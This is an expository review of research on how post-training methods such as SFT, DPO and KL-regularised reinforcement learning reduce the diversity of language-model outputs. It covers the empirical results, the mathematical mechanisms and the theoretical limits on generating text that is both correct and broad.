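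The RL-Zero models kept their spread on maths (93%) at least partly because training had changed them so little. On the school maths problems in GSM8K, the six models solved between 50% and 61% per attempt, close to the base model's 56% and well below Instruct's 80% and Think's 93%. They therefore don't show that a model could have Think's accuracy together with the base model's variety.

### Better stories, but fewer kinds of story

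Creative writing started with the most variety. Sixteen stories from the base model contained about 6.9 different ideas by the Vendi score, while sixteen from either final model contained about 2.6. The average distance between stories fell by about 63%. Yet an AI judge (GPT-4.1 mini) preferred the final models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

The new model is better for someone who wants one bedtime story, but a magazine editor who receives two hundred submissions written with it may find the same few plots repeated across them.

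The 97% win rate may overstate the improvement in quality. A base model is easy to beat because it hasn't learned to treat a prompt as a request, and AI judges tend to favor polished prose more than human readers do. But the RL-Zero models, whose training didn't reward good stories, kept almost all of the base model's spread and won only about half of their comparisons. Here, open-ended quality and spread moved in opposite directions, which is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the shared-capability explanation unless that explanation excludes spread.

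Most of the rise in win rate and most of the loss of spread came at the SFT stage. After SFT alone, Instruct won 93% of comparisons and had lost 49% of its spread. DPO and reinforcement learning removed another 13 points of spread and raised the win rate by 4 points. It is hard to tell whether this further loss of spread came with better stories, because a win rate above 90% can't rise much however good the stories get.

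Summarization shows the tradeoff between spread and quality more clearly, because the judge compared the summaries with reference summaries and scores could still rise or fall. On CNN and Daily Mail news articles, Instruct's DPO stage reduced spread by 53 points and raised the win rate from 20% to 95%. On Reddit posts, it reduced spread by 19 points, and the win rate fell from 72% to 70%. If reliability and range traded off at a fixed rate, the results for two such similar tasks shouldn't differ this much.

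### Does writing out the reasoning narrow the answers?

The Think model might give similar answers because it always reasons in the same format first. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning section at the start of each response, so the model went straight to its answer.

Think's accuracy dropped sharply, by 18 points on GSM8K and 32 on HumanEval, the set of short programming tasks. Its average spread on the twelve tasks other than summarisation stayed at about 0.12, compared with 0.31 for the base model, with both averages taken from the study's task-by-task scores. The format had improved the model's accuracy without making its answers more alike.

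Summaries are an exception that the paper's conclusion omits. Without reasoning, Think's spread on the Reddit posts doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35, and it also roughly doubled on the two sets of news articles. But the Reddit summaries got much worse. Their win rate against the reference summaries fell from 38% to 13%, below the base model's 26%. The extra variety probably came from summaries that were bad in different ways.

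Users can't expect to get useful variety back by turning reasoning off, because for most tasks the loss of variety is already in the model's weights.

### How much of the loss is only lost mistakes?

Suppose three models answer "What is 18 × 25?" eight times each. A model can get the right answer by taking a quarter of 1,800 or by subtracting 50 from 500, or it can make one of two common mistakes. Treating all four as unrelated ideas gives the following Vendi scores.

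| Model | Quarter of 1,800 | 500 minus 50 | First slip | Second slip | Ideas in all answers | Ideas in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Trained, version A | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Trained, version B | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Version A has half the base model's spread, but it lost only mistakes. Version B lost the mistakes and one of the good methods. Its variety score fell by 3 across all answers and by 1 across correct answers, so a third of the variety it lost was among correct answers.

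Karouzos and colleagues did the same with average distances. They call the spread over all answers D_a and the spread over correct answers D_c, and they looked at how much of the fall in D_a also appears in D_c:

genuine share = (fall in D_c) / (fall in D_a).

They could do this on six tasks whose answers a program can check. IFEval contains instructions such as keeping to a word limit, and MBPP contains simple Python problems. The second column below gives the shares stated in the paper, and the third gives the shares recalculated from the paper's scores for the final Think and Instruct models.

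| Task | Genuine share, as stated | Genuine share, recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 83% | 91–95% |
| Maths (three sets) | 57–64% | 60–71% |
| MBPP | 38% | 62–65% |
| HumanEval | under 10% | about 10% (Instruct only) |

The columns differ most on MBPP. The stated 38% may be the share due to lost mistakes, which is 35–38% when calculated from the scores. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but IFEval is highest and HumanEval lowest either way.

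That order makes sense because thousands of different replies can satisfy "answer in under 100 words". Most of the base model's variety on IFEval was therefore legitimate, as was most of the variety that post-training removed. A programming problem with a strict specification allows fewer different answers, and the base model's HumanEval answers were nearly all wrong.

The HumanEval figure is also the least trustworthy. The base model solved only 14% of the problems within sixteen attempts, and measuring the distance between correct answers requires at least two per problem. Its score for correct answers therefore rests on at most 23 of the 164 problems. These were presumably the easiest, which may have fewer sensible solutions. The post-trained models' scores cover nearly the whole set. A fair comparison would score all the models on the same problems.

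Measures designed for code show some narrowing that the general-purpose embeddings may miss. One compares the structure of working programs, ignoring superficial differences in layout. On HumanEval it fell from 0.59 for the base model to 0.53 for Think, and didn't fall at all for Instruct. An embedding model trained on code found a somewhat larger drop, from 0.17 to 0.13 for Think and 0.14 for Instruct. On MBPP the structural measure fell much further, from 0.93 to 0.59 for Think and 0.69 for Instruct. (The paper's text sets Think's 0.53 on HumanEval against a figure of 0.89, but the 0.89 belongs to MBPP, so the contrast on HumanEval is much weaker than it sounds.)

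Spread over all answers can hide how similar a model's correct answers are. After extra training on code, one of the RL-Zero models solved 67% of HumanEval problems per attempt, up from the base model's 1.6%, and its overall spread was slightly higher than the base model's, at 0.44 against 0.41. But most of that variety was in its incorrect answers. Its correct answers had a spread of 0.07, lower than Instruct's 0.09.

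Post-training can also reduce variety among correct answers while improving accuracy only slightly. Instruct's reinforcement-learning stage raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 77% to 80%, while the spread among its correct answers fell from 0.137 to 0.074. Removing mistakes can't explain that drop, because the spread was measured only among correct answers.

### Why studies reach opposite verdicts

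Some researchers conclude that preference tuning *increases* useful variety. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families 108 programming prompts that described the input but left open what the program should do with it. The models wrote 32 programs per prompt. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input. Two programs counted as different if they returned different results on any of those inputs, so renaming a variable or rearranging the code did not count.

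Shypula and colleagues found that preference-tuned models had much less variety than base models on an ordinary embedding measure, by 2.3 standard deviations. But they had more, by 1.3 standard deviations, on "effective semantic diversity", which counts variety only when it comes with quality. They also scored higher on this measure than models trained only with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Among valid programs alone, however, the preference-tuned models' outputs were more repetitive than those of the SFT models.

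Those results are compatible. Suppose a base model writes 32 programs, of which 4 run, and all 4 do different things. A preference-tuned model also writes 32, of which 24 run, and those 24 do 12 different things between them.

| Measure | Base model | Preference-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that run | 4 of 32 | 24 of 32 |
| Different working programs, as a share of all 32 | 12.5% | 37.5% |
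| Different working programs, as a share of those that run | 100% | 50% |

The second model is the better choice for someone who wants as many usable ideas as possible from 32 attempts, but the last row is a concern for anyone who fears that every user will end up with the same program. "Quality-filtered diversity" can refer to either calculation, and in this example the two lead to opposite conclusions.

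Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, are on the less worried side of this dispute because they interpret much of the lost variety as quality control. Karouzos and colleagues answer that both sides are partly right, and that how far each is right depends on the task.

Much probably depends on how good the base model was. Shypula and colleagues' Llama 3.1 base model rarely wrote programs that ran, so post-training could add many working ones. On GSM8K, the Olmo 3 base model already got about half its answers right, and those correct answers contained 1.7 different ideas by the Vendi score. The post-trained model, Think, got about fifteen of its sixteen answers right, and those contained 1.3. Post-training there added many correct answers without adding new ways of solving the problem.

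For stories, Shypula and colleagues had an AI judge rate quality and similarity from 0 to 1. They scored each pair of stories by multiplying the two quality ratings by how different the stories were. Two good but rather similar stories might score 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 ≈ 0.24, and two weak but very different ones 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.13. Because quality counts twice and difference only once, the measure favours models that write better individual stories. Preference-tuned models scored 1.5 standard deviations above base models on this measure, but 4.6 below them on difference alone.

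All of these measures also miss variety *within* an answer. If a user asks how to cheer up a friend, a base model might suggest a walk in one answer, a film in another and a phone call in a third, while a post-trained model lists all three every time. The answers no longer differ from one another, but each user sees more options. That may be a good trade for advice, but it doesn't work for short stories, because a single story can't follow three alternative plots.

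### What identical answers do to estimates of uncertainty

People tend to trust a model's answer if it gives the same one ten times, and to check if it gives five different ones. Several automatic methods for spotting made-up answers work this way. They group repeated answers by meaning and calculate the entropy −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each group. Ten answers in one group give 0, and ten in separate groups give log 10, or about 2.30.

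In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) tested how post-training affects this signal. Liu ran 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark whose questions invite popular misconceptions, ten times each on the base and instruct versions of Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba. The ten answers to each question fell into an average of 9.26 groups for the base model and 3.58 for the instruct model. All ten answers fell into a single group on 28.5% of questions for the instruct model and 1% for the base model.

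When every answer is in one group, the entropy is 0 whether the answer is right or wrong. If a model is asked ten times whether you have to wait 24 hours before reporting a missing person and says "yes" every time, it looks confident, but it may just have learned to repeat one wrong answer. On such questions, the method distinguishes right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

Liu found a partial substitute in the model's probabilities for each word, which show how unsure it was as it wrote. This signal is weak, but it requires only one answer. On the single-group questions from the full set of 790, it ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

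More spread wouldn't automatically fix the problem. The base model's average entropy was 2.16, close to the maximum of 2.30, so its answers to almost every question varied widely. Variation can only help flag errors if it is greater on the questions a model gets wrong.

The size of the gap also depends on how long the answers are and how they are grouped. Liu's main comparison, which found 9.26 groups for the base model and 3.58 for the instruct model, cut answers off after 40 tokens and grouped them by shared pairs of letters. With a limit of 200 tokens, on a subset of 50 questions, the instruct model's answers fell into 8.30 groups. Some of that increase is an artefact, because longer texts share fewer letter pairs even when they mean the same thing. The narrowing is still real. When Liu grouped answers by embeddings instead, the instruct model's answers at 200 tokens formed a single group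 on 33.5% of questions, while the base model's never did.

Other models lost far less by the same count:

| Base model and final version | Groups before | After SFT | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, instruct | 9.26 | not published | 3.58 |
| Mistral-7B, Zephyr | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Tulu 3 | 9.46 | 9.02 | 9.31 |

Tulu 3 kept nearly all of its groups through SFT, DPO and RLVR, so those three stages don't have to make a model's answers uniform. But West and Potts also tested Tulu 3, and at the same size it won 22% of its hide-and-seek rounds, while its base model won 67%. The same post-training left short factual answers about as varied as before but made the choice of hiding place highly predictable, so one number from one task isn't enough to describe how much variety a model has lost.

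### Can users still ask for something different?

All the measures so far describe what a model does by default. A narrow default would matter less if users could get other answers by asking.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested this with everyday dilemmas that have two reasonable answers, each expressing one side of a cultural value, such as personal independence versus loyalty to the group. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side, then tested them on new dilemmas. After SFT on a small fraction of the data, the models chose the trained side on nearly every question.

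At first the models could still take the other side when a prompt explicitly told them to. With more training, they increasingly chose the trained side whichever one the prompt requested. Some versions that no longer picked the opposing option from a pair could still argue for it in their own words, though further training weakened that ability too. The same decline appeared with RLHF and DPO, and it was worse when the KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting point, was weaker.

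The researchers then checked whether the models were refusing the request or had lost the ability to interpret it. In most failures, the model could no longer identify which of the two answers matched the value in the prompt. Refusals accounted for only a small share.

This training was far more one-sided than anything a company would do to a product, so the results don't show how much ordinary assistants have lost. They do show that a model's default answers and its ability to depart from them can change separately. When Dierking and colleagues trained the narrowed models further, but only to recognise which answer expressed which value, the models regained much of their ability to take the other side on request, while their default answers stayed mostly as one-sided as before.

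## Why does training for good answers narrow them?

Suppose a base model solves a maths problem by method A in 40% of attempts and by method B in 10%, and fails in the other half. A version that always solves the problem could use A 80% of the time and B 20%, use each half the time, or use only A. So the model can become reliable without dropping B. If post-training removes B anyway, the reason lies in the examples the model imitated, the reward it was trained to earn, the way training samples answers, or the preferences of the people who judged those answers.

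### Imitating too few teachers

Researchers measure how far one set of probabilities is from another with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. It is 0 when p and q are identical, and swapping p and q changes its value. Forward KL puts the target first and the model second, so it becomes large when the model rarely gives an answer that is common in the target. Reverse KL puts the model first, so it becomes large when the model often gives answers that are rare in the target. It is much more lenient towards a model that leaves some of the target's answers out.

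*Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) proves that SFT minimises the forward KL divergence from the example answers to the model. If 20% of the examples use method B and the model uses it 1% of the time, the divergence is 0.43. If the model uses B 39% of the time, which is as far off in percentage points, the divergence is 0.08. If the model never uses B, the divergence is infinite. SFT therefore strongly discourages a model from dropping a method that its examples contain.

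Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does nothing to preserve a method that the examples leave out. If every example uses method A, a model that imitates them perfectly will stop using method B. Olmo 3's Think model was trained on solutions from only two teacher models, and Karouzos and colleagues attribute its steep loss of spread at the SFT stage to this. They recommend using more teachers and more styles, but leave a direct test of the data mix to future work.

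*When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) comes closer to such a test. It trained language models to play games in which several moves can be equally good. Plain SFT made the models more accurate, but they then chose the same move almost every time they saw a given position. Training on several optimal moves per position reduced this narrowing. Only the combination of this training and written reasoning consistently kept some variety at relatively high accuracy. The added moves were all optimal, so the models didn't need to learn bad moves to become more varied.

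SFT can also widen a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models start out more varied than the target data and others less, and that fine-tuning can bring both closer to it. ("Mode collapse" usually means a severe loss of spread, a mode being a cluster of likely answers.) The narrowing from imitation therefore comes from the choice of data. A developer may have a good reason to rely on one excellent teacher, such as a shortage of correct solutions from other sources, but correctness doesn't require it.

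### What the reward and the KL penalty aim for

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and each answer y earns a reward R(y). Developers often add a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage. Training then tries to maximise

J(π) = E[R] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where π is the model's set of probabilities, π_ref is the reference model's, E[R] is the average reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

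The best possible π has a simple formula. Define

G(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives log π_ref(y) = log G(y) − R(y)/β + log Z. Substituting this into the penalty cancels the average reward and leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖G).

The first term is the same for every π. The second is never positive and equals 0 only when π is G, so G is the optimum. Maximising the penalised reward is therefore equivalent to minimising the reverse KL from the model to G, as *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) explains.

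Z cancels when one compares two answers, so their odds at the optimum are

G(y₁)/G(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] × exp((R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β).

Methods A and B are both correct, so a program that checks answers gives both a reward of 1. The exponential is exp(0) = 1, and the odds stay at 4 to 1 whatever β is. Wrong answers earn 0 and become exp(1/β) times rarer relative to right ones. With β at 0.02, they practically disappear, leaving A at 80% and B at 20%. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes this as filtering. As β approaches 0, the target becomes the base model's distribution with the wrong answers removed.

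When rewards are unequal, even a small gap can make one answer far more likely than another. Suppose a reward model gives one story 0.8 and another 0.7, and the reference model was equally likely to write either. With β at 0.02, the odds in favor of the first story become exp(0.1/0.02) = exp(5), or about 148 to 1. With β at 0.001, a commonly used value, they exceed 10^43 to 1. The gap of 0.1 might reflect a real difference in quality, one group's taste or an error in the reward model, but it changes the odds by the same amount in each case.

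*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses these odds to argue that common settings make a narrow distribution the target of training. Better optimisation would only bring the model closer to that target. The paper proves that a weak penalty concentrates nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring answers, and that equal rewards never make a rare answer more common relative to a frequent one.

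The second result is less alarming than the paper's title suggests, because leaving the odds at 4 to 1 preserves the reference model's existing imbalance between A and B rather than narrowing the choice. If that imbalance had been 10,000 to 1, users would hardly ever see method B before or after training.

A stronger penalty doesn't reliably produce variety either. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' examples, a common answer gets a reward of 0.75 and an answer about 6.7 times rarer gets 1. The two are equally likely at the optimum only when the penalty's weight, β, is about 0.13. The rarer answer is more likely if β is lower, and the common one if it is higher.

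*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because the optimum gives some probability to every answer the reference model could produce. That is mathematically true, but in practice no user will see an answer whose probability is 1 in 10^43. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty's role better. Maximising the average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and the penalty only opposes that pressure.

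GX-Chen and colleagues' fix is to change the rewards. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), picks the good answer z that is most common under the reference model. Every answer above a chosen quality threshold then receives

R(z) + β log(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)).

With β at 0.02, method B gets a bonus of 0.02 × log 4 ≈ 0.028, which is just enough to offset A's advantage and make the two equally likely. Rewards for answers below the threshold don't change.

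The team first tested MARA by asking a small model to pick 1 or 2 at random, with either number earning full reward. In all but one of the runs with ordinary rewards, the model ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the base model already produced more often. In many of the MARA runs, the model produced the two numbers about equally often and still learned the required format.

The results on creative chat questions were more mixed. The two versions of MARA scored 1.45 and 1.60 with a reward model that hadn't been used in training, compared with 1.32 and 1.28 for two standard methods. They also gave more distinct kinds of answer (4.14 and 4.62, against 3.96 and 3.88), although the smaller gain is within the margin of error. But MARA didn't restore the average difference in meaning between answers, which was 0.19 for all four trained models, down from 0.22 for the base model.

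The random-number test also shows that the formula for the optimum explains only part of the narrowing. Both numbers earned the same reward, so perfect training would have preserved the base model's mixture of 1s and 2s, but most ordinary runs lost it.

### Common right answers crowd out rare ones

The formula gives the end point of ideal training, but real training uses a limited number of answers at a time. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, samples several answers to the same prompt, then makes those that score above the group's average more likely. A group of eight answers from the base model might contain three that use A, one that uses B and four that are wrong.

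If B's probability is only 2%, the chance that a group of eight contains no B is 0.98^8, or about 85%. Updates from groups without B raise A's probability, and since probabilities must add up to one, B's tends to fall even though B is correct.

*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) states this formally. Among correct answers, the ones the base model already favours are more likely to gain probability. If training included every correct answer, each would gain in proportion to its starting probability. A would go from 40% to 80% and B from 10% to 20%, so A would still be four times as likely as B. In this analysis, the odds shift because training leaves out some of the rare answers.

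Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, find a feedback loop that operates even without bad luck in sampling. They model training as a continuous flow of probability between solutions. One method they analyse is STaR, in which a model writes solutions, keeps the correct ones, trains on them and repeats. For two correct solutions,

d/dt log(p_A/p_B) = (p_A − p_B)/ρ,

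where ρ is the total probability of all correct solutions. In the running example, the right-hand side is (0.4 − 0.1)/0.5 = 0.6. It is positive, so A's lead grows, which makes the right-hand side larger and the lead grow faster still. If A and B are the only correct solutions, solving the equation gives odds of 4 to 1 at the start, about 19 to 1 after two units of training time and about 125 to 1 after four. Two equally common solutions would stay level in theory, but any small imbalance starts the loop.

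The published paper reports the same kind of amplification for an idealised GRPO. An earlier version found that GRPO preserved the odds except for random drift, so the result may depend on how one simplifies the algorithm. *G²RPO* supports the published version. It describes correct strategies competing under GRPO until one dominates, and proposes extra credit for those the model underuses.

*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that GRPO without a KL penalty eventually settles on a single answer with probability 1, in a simplified setting with a fixed list of possible answers and small enough training steps. The proof concerns training that never stops, whereas real runs end. The Olmo 3 models that had only reinforcement learning kept 93% of their base model's spread. Karouzos and colleagues even found that reinforcement learning without a KL penalty slightly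 reversed the narrowing caused by DPO.

A model does not become more accurate by going from using method A 80% of the time to using it always, so this narrowing comes from how training updates the model, which developers can change. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each reward by the answer's current probability. A method used 20% of the time would then receive four times as much reward per appearance as one used 80% of the time, which offsets its rarity.

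An entropy bonus is a cruder remedy because it rewards the model for spreading its probability over more answers, whether or not they are right. In Luyten and van der Schaar's analysis, with a reward of 1 for correct answers, each wrong answer ends up about exp(−1/ε) times as likely as each right one, where ε is the bonus's weight. That makes it about 1/22,000 as likely when ε is 0.1, but 1/7 as likely when ε is 0.5. Since there are usually far more wrong answers than right ones, a large bonus can make wrong answers common. They propose penalising similarity among correct answers only, and prove that under mild conditions training then settles on a stable, varied mixture. Without a good measure of similarity, though, the model may be rewarded for rewording one method.

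### Does the direction of the divergence matter?

Kruszewski and colleagues blame much of the narrowing on reverse KL, because it lets a model miss parts of its target distribution. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also argue that researchers have paid too little attention to alternatives to it. But forward and reverse KL are both 0 when the model matches its target exactly, so the choice between them matters only when the model can't match the target or training stops before it does.

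*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how such a limit can favour a narrow model. Suppose a base model uses two correct methods equally often, and training could make it either 98% accurate using both or 99% accurate using only one. Dropping one method adds log 2 ≈ 0.69 to the KL divergence from the base model, while the extra percentage point of accuracy is worth 0.01/β on the same scale. The narrow model therefore scores higher whenever β is below about 0.014. Here, rewarding correctness does contribute to the narrowing, because this model is slightly less accurate when it uses both methods.

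Kruszewski and colleagues tested the effect of direction by training a model with 7 billion weights on about 10,000 theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. All the versions trained with their method had the same target, the base model with its wrong proofs filtered out, but the divergence ranged from forward to reverse KL. Versions near the forward end solved the most held-out theorems at least once in 256 attempts, while those near the reverse end were right most often on a single attempt. The objective affects coverage, but no setting was best on both measures.

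GX-Chen and colleagues consider the direction of the KL divergence less important, because a flexible model can match a complicated target under either one. They also warn that a forward KL *penalty* won't necessarily produce variety. It keeps the model close to the reference, which isn't the same as minimising the forward KL to the ideal target. Its optimum is different but still leaves the odds between equally rewarded answers unchanged. In a maths experiment, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that a reverse penalty worked better than a forward one, probably because the forward penalty kept too much randomness.

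SFT can preserve less of a model's earlier range than reinforcement learning does, although the usual labels, "mass-covering" for forward KL and "mode-seeking" for reverse KL, can suggest the opposite. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that SFT may take probability away from things the model already did well in order to cover new examples. Reinforcement learning adjusts answers the model already produces, and can leave its other behaviour alone. Olmo 3's Think model fits this pattern, since it lost most of its spread during SFT and none during reinforcement learning. The Instruct model, whose second round of SFT used broader data, had its sharpest drop in spread during DPO.

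### Raters prefer familiar text

For stories and jokes, training depends on what people prefer. Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people favour text that feels familiar, and that this bias makes models more predictable. They cite psychological research showing that people tend to like things they have seen before and to judge statements as more truthful when they are easy to read.

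To test for the bias, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same prompt and the same correctness rating. As a measure of familiarity, they used the probability that a base model gave each answer, averaged over its tokens. They then fitted the equation

reward = true quality + α log π_ref(y) + noise,

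where a positive α means that raters prefer more typical text at equal quality. The estimate was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, with a margin of 0.07 each. Under the standard model of pairwise choice that the paper uses, an α of 0.57 means that if one answer is 2.7 times as probable per token as another, raters prefer it about 64% of the time.

The data don't fully separate familiarity from quality. One of two equally correct answers can be clearer or better organised, and clear writing may be more predictable to a base model, so some of the measured "bias" could be a reasonable preference for better explanations.

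Reinforcement learning can amplify even a modest preference. Substituting the biased reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality/β).

Suppose two jokes are equally good, but the reference model is four times as likely to tell the first. Without the bias, the odds stay at 4 to 1. If α equals β, the exponent is 2 and the odds become 16 to 1. The bias can have this effect on equally good jokes even if it is too weak to matter when their real quality differs.

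The strength of this effect in practice is hard to judge because the formula uses the probability of a whole answer, while the HelpSteer estimate uses an average per token. For answers of 100 tokens, converting between the two divides α by 100. With β at 0.1, that lowers the exponent from 6.7 to about 1.06, which would turn odds of 4 to 1 into only 4.3 to 1. The study gives good evidence that the preference exists, but weaker evidence that it is a main cause of the lost spread.

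Collecting more ratings of the same kind wouldn't remove the bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out that a reward model that predicted people's choices perfectly would reproduce their preference for conventional answers. Raters also usually compare two single answers, so someone who picks the more familiar joke each time has no chance to notice and object that the model now tells everyone the same joke.

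### Shared capability or shared pressure?

These mechanisms mostly support the shared-pressure explanation, at least for spread. Whether a model keeps its range of correct answers depends on its teachers, rewards, update rule and raters, all of which developers can change. The experiments with several optimal moves and with MARA suggest that such changes can help, but those experiments used narrow tasks or small models.

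The shared-capability explanation is still plausible for models with limited capacity. If keeping several methods in use makes each one less accurate, a developer has to choose between range and accuracy. The Lean results are compatible with this, since the versions with the best coverage weren't the most accurate on a single attempt. They don't prove it, because a better training method might improve both coverage and single-attempt accuracy.

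The mechanisms that narrow a model's answers have less to do with how good each open-ended answer is. Training with a reward model can make each story better while making the stories more alike, so a general ability could still underlie the quality of a single answer.

The causes also differ between exact and open-ended tasks. Correct programs can earn equal rewards, so code loses variety mainly because the training examples are narrow and common solutions crowd out rare ones. Stories lose variety for these reasons too, but also because their rewards differ slightly and raters prefer the familiar. A developer who restored variety in code by sampling more solutions per problem might therefore see no improvement in stories.

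## Must a model give up range to stay correct?

Teachers, rewards and update rules can all narrow a model's answers, and developers can change all of them. But theorists have proved that a model that learns only from correct examples often can't rule out every error while keeping every correct answer possible. This limit comes from what the examples can reveal, so it holds for every training method. Such a model can still cover a large share of the correct answers, and the limit disappears if the model also sees enough examples of errors.

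### Learning from valid examples alone

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) treats text generation as a game. A "language" here is any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical sentences or all programs that run. The game starts with a list of candidate languages, which may be infinite as long as its entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. An adversary secretly picks one candidate as the target and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string turns up eventually. After each example, a generator must output a string that the adversary hasn't revealed. Nobody tells the generator whether its output was valid. It wins if, after some finite number of steps, all its outputs belong to the target.

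Suppose the candidates are "all whole numbers from 1 up", "all whole numbers from 2 up", and so on. After seeing 12, 7 and 30, the generator can output 31, which is valid wherever the target starts. If it always adds one to the largest number so far, it never makes a mistake, even without identifying where the target starts. But it will never output 8, which must be valid because 7 is.

Most lists are harder. Trusting the first candidate that fits all the examples so far fails when that candidate contains the whole target plus some invalid strings, because no valid example will ever contradict it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm instead risks choosing a candidate that is too small. It keeps a chain of candidates that fit the examples, each contained in the one before, and outputs strings from the last one it has reached. Eventually the target joins the chain, and every later candidate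 lies inside the target.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that this works for every countable list. That was surprising, because Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown decades earlier that *naming* the target from valid examples is impossible for most interesting lists. However, the algorithm's chain may keep shrinking forever, so that the outputs come from a smaller and smaller part of the target. Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether every winning generator must lose range in this way.

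### Correct and complete

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, asked whether a generator could have both consistency and breadth. In their version, the training examples are drawn at random from the target, and the trained generator can produce many different strings. A generator is consistent if the probability that it can output anything invalid or already seen falls to zero as the examples accumulate. It has breadth if the probability that it can output every unseen valid string rises to one.

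They proved that consistency and breadth are incompatible for any countable list whose target cannot be identified from valid examples. The proof covers every generator for which a program can decide whether a given string is a possible output. This includes ordinary language models, because a program can multiply the probabilities of the string's successive tokens and check whether the result is above zero. If breadth is not required, every countable list has a consistent generator whose chance of error shrinks exponentially with the number of examples.

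The proof assumes, for contradiction, that a generator has both properties. Once it has seen enough examples, its possible outputs and the examples together make up exactly the target. Anyone can then tell whether a string is valid by checking whether the generator could produce it, so valid examples alone are enough to label strings as valid or invalid.

Gold showed in 1967 that such marks are enough to identify any target on a countable list. One keeps guessing the first candidate that agrees with every mark so far. Each wrong candidate ahead of the target disagrees with it about some string, so a mark eventually eliminates that candidate. The generator would therefore make it possible to identify a target that nobody can identify. (Random examples require an extra step, which is to prove that they don't make such a list identifiable either.)

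Later proofs did not need the condition on generators. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, found a list on which no generator has both properties. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, extended this to every countable list whose target cannot be identified.

### All the numbers, or all but one

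One of Charikar and Pabbaraju's examples shows that a failure of breadth can be very small. In a version with positive whole numbers, the possible targets are "all numbers", "all but 1", "all but 2" and so on. No finite set of examples can establish that the target is "all numbers", because any number that hasn't appeared yet might be the missing one.

Consider a generator that can output any unseen number except the smallest.

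| Numbers seen so far | Number left out | If the target is "all but 4" | If the target is "all numbers" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 6 | 3 | Misses 3 and might output 4 | Misses 3 |
| 1, 2, 3, 6 | 4 | Exactly right | Misses 4 |
| 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | 4 | Exactly right | Misses 4 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 7 | Ruled out, since 4 has appeared | Misses 7 |

If one number is missing, the generator ends up exactly right and stays that way. If none is missing, it never makes an error, but at every step there is one valid number it can't produce.

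No generator can avoid this. The adversary can hold back 1 and reveal 2, 3, 4 and so on. A generator with both properties must eventually exclude 1, because the target may be "all but 1". As soon as it does, the adversary reveals 1, holds back some new number, and waits for the generator to exclude that one. If the adversary repeats this forever, every number appears, so the target is "all numbers", and the generator has excluded a valid number infinitely many times.

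Strict breadth therefore fails on this list, but only one number out of infinitely many is lost. Charikar and Pabbaraju propose a more forgiving standard, exhaustive generation, which allows finitely many mistakes and counts strings the generator has already seen or produced as covered. A generator can meet that standard here by ignoring the examples and listing 1, 2, 3 and so on, which leaves nothing out and makes at most one mistake.

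For some other lists of candidates, even exhaustive generation is impossible. Suppose the candidates are all the integers, or all the integers from some starting point up. If the examples so far are 0, 1, 2 and so on, the target could be the integers from 0 up, so the generator must eventually stop producing negative numbers, apart from finitely many mistakes. The adversary then reveals −1, waits for the generator to settle on a new lower limit, reveals −2, and so on. If the target is all the integers, the generator leaves out infinitely many valid numbers each time it settles.

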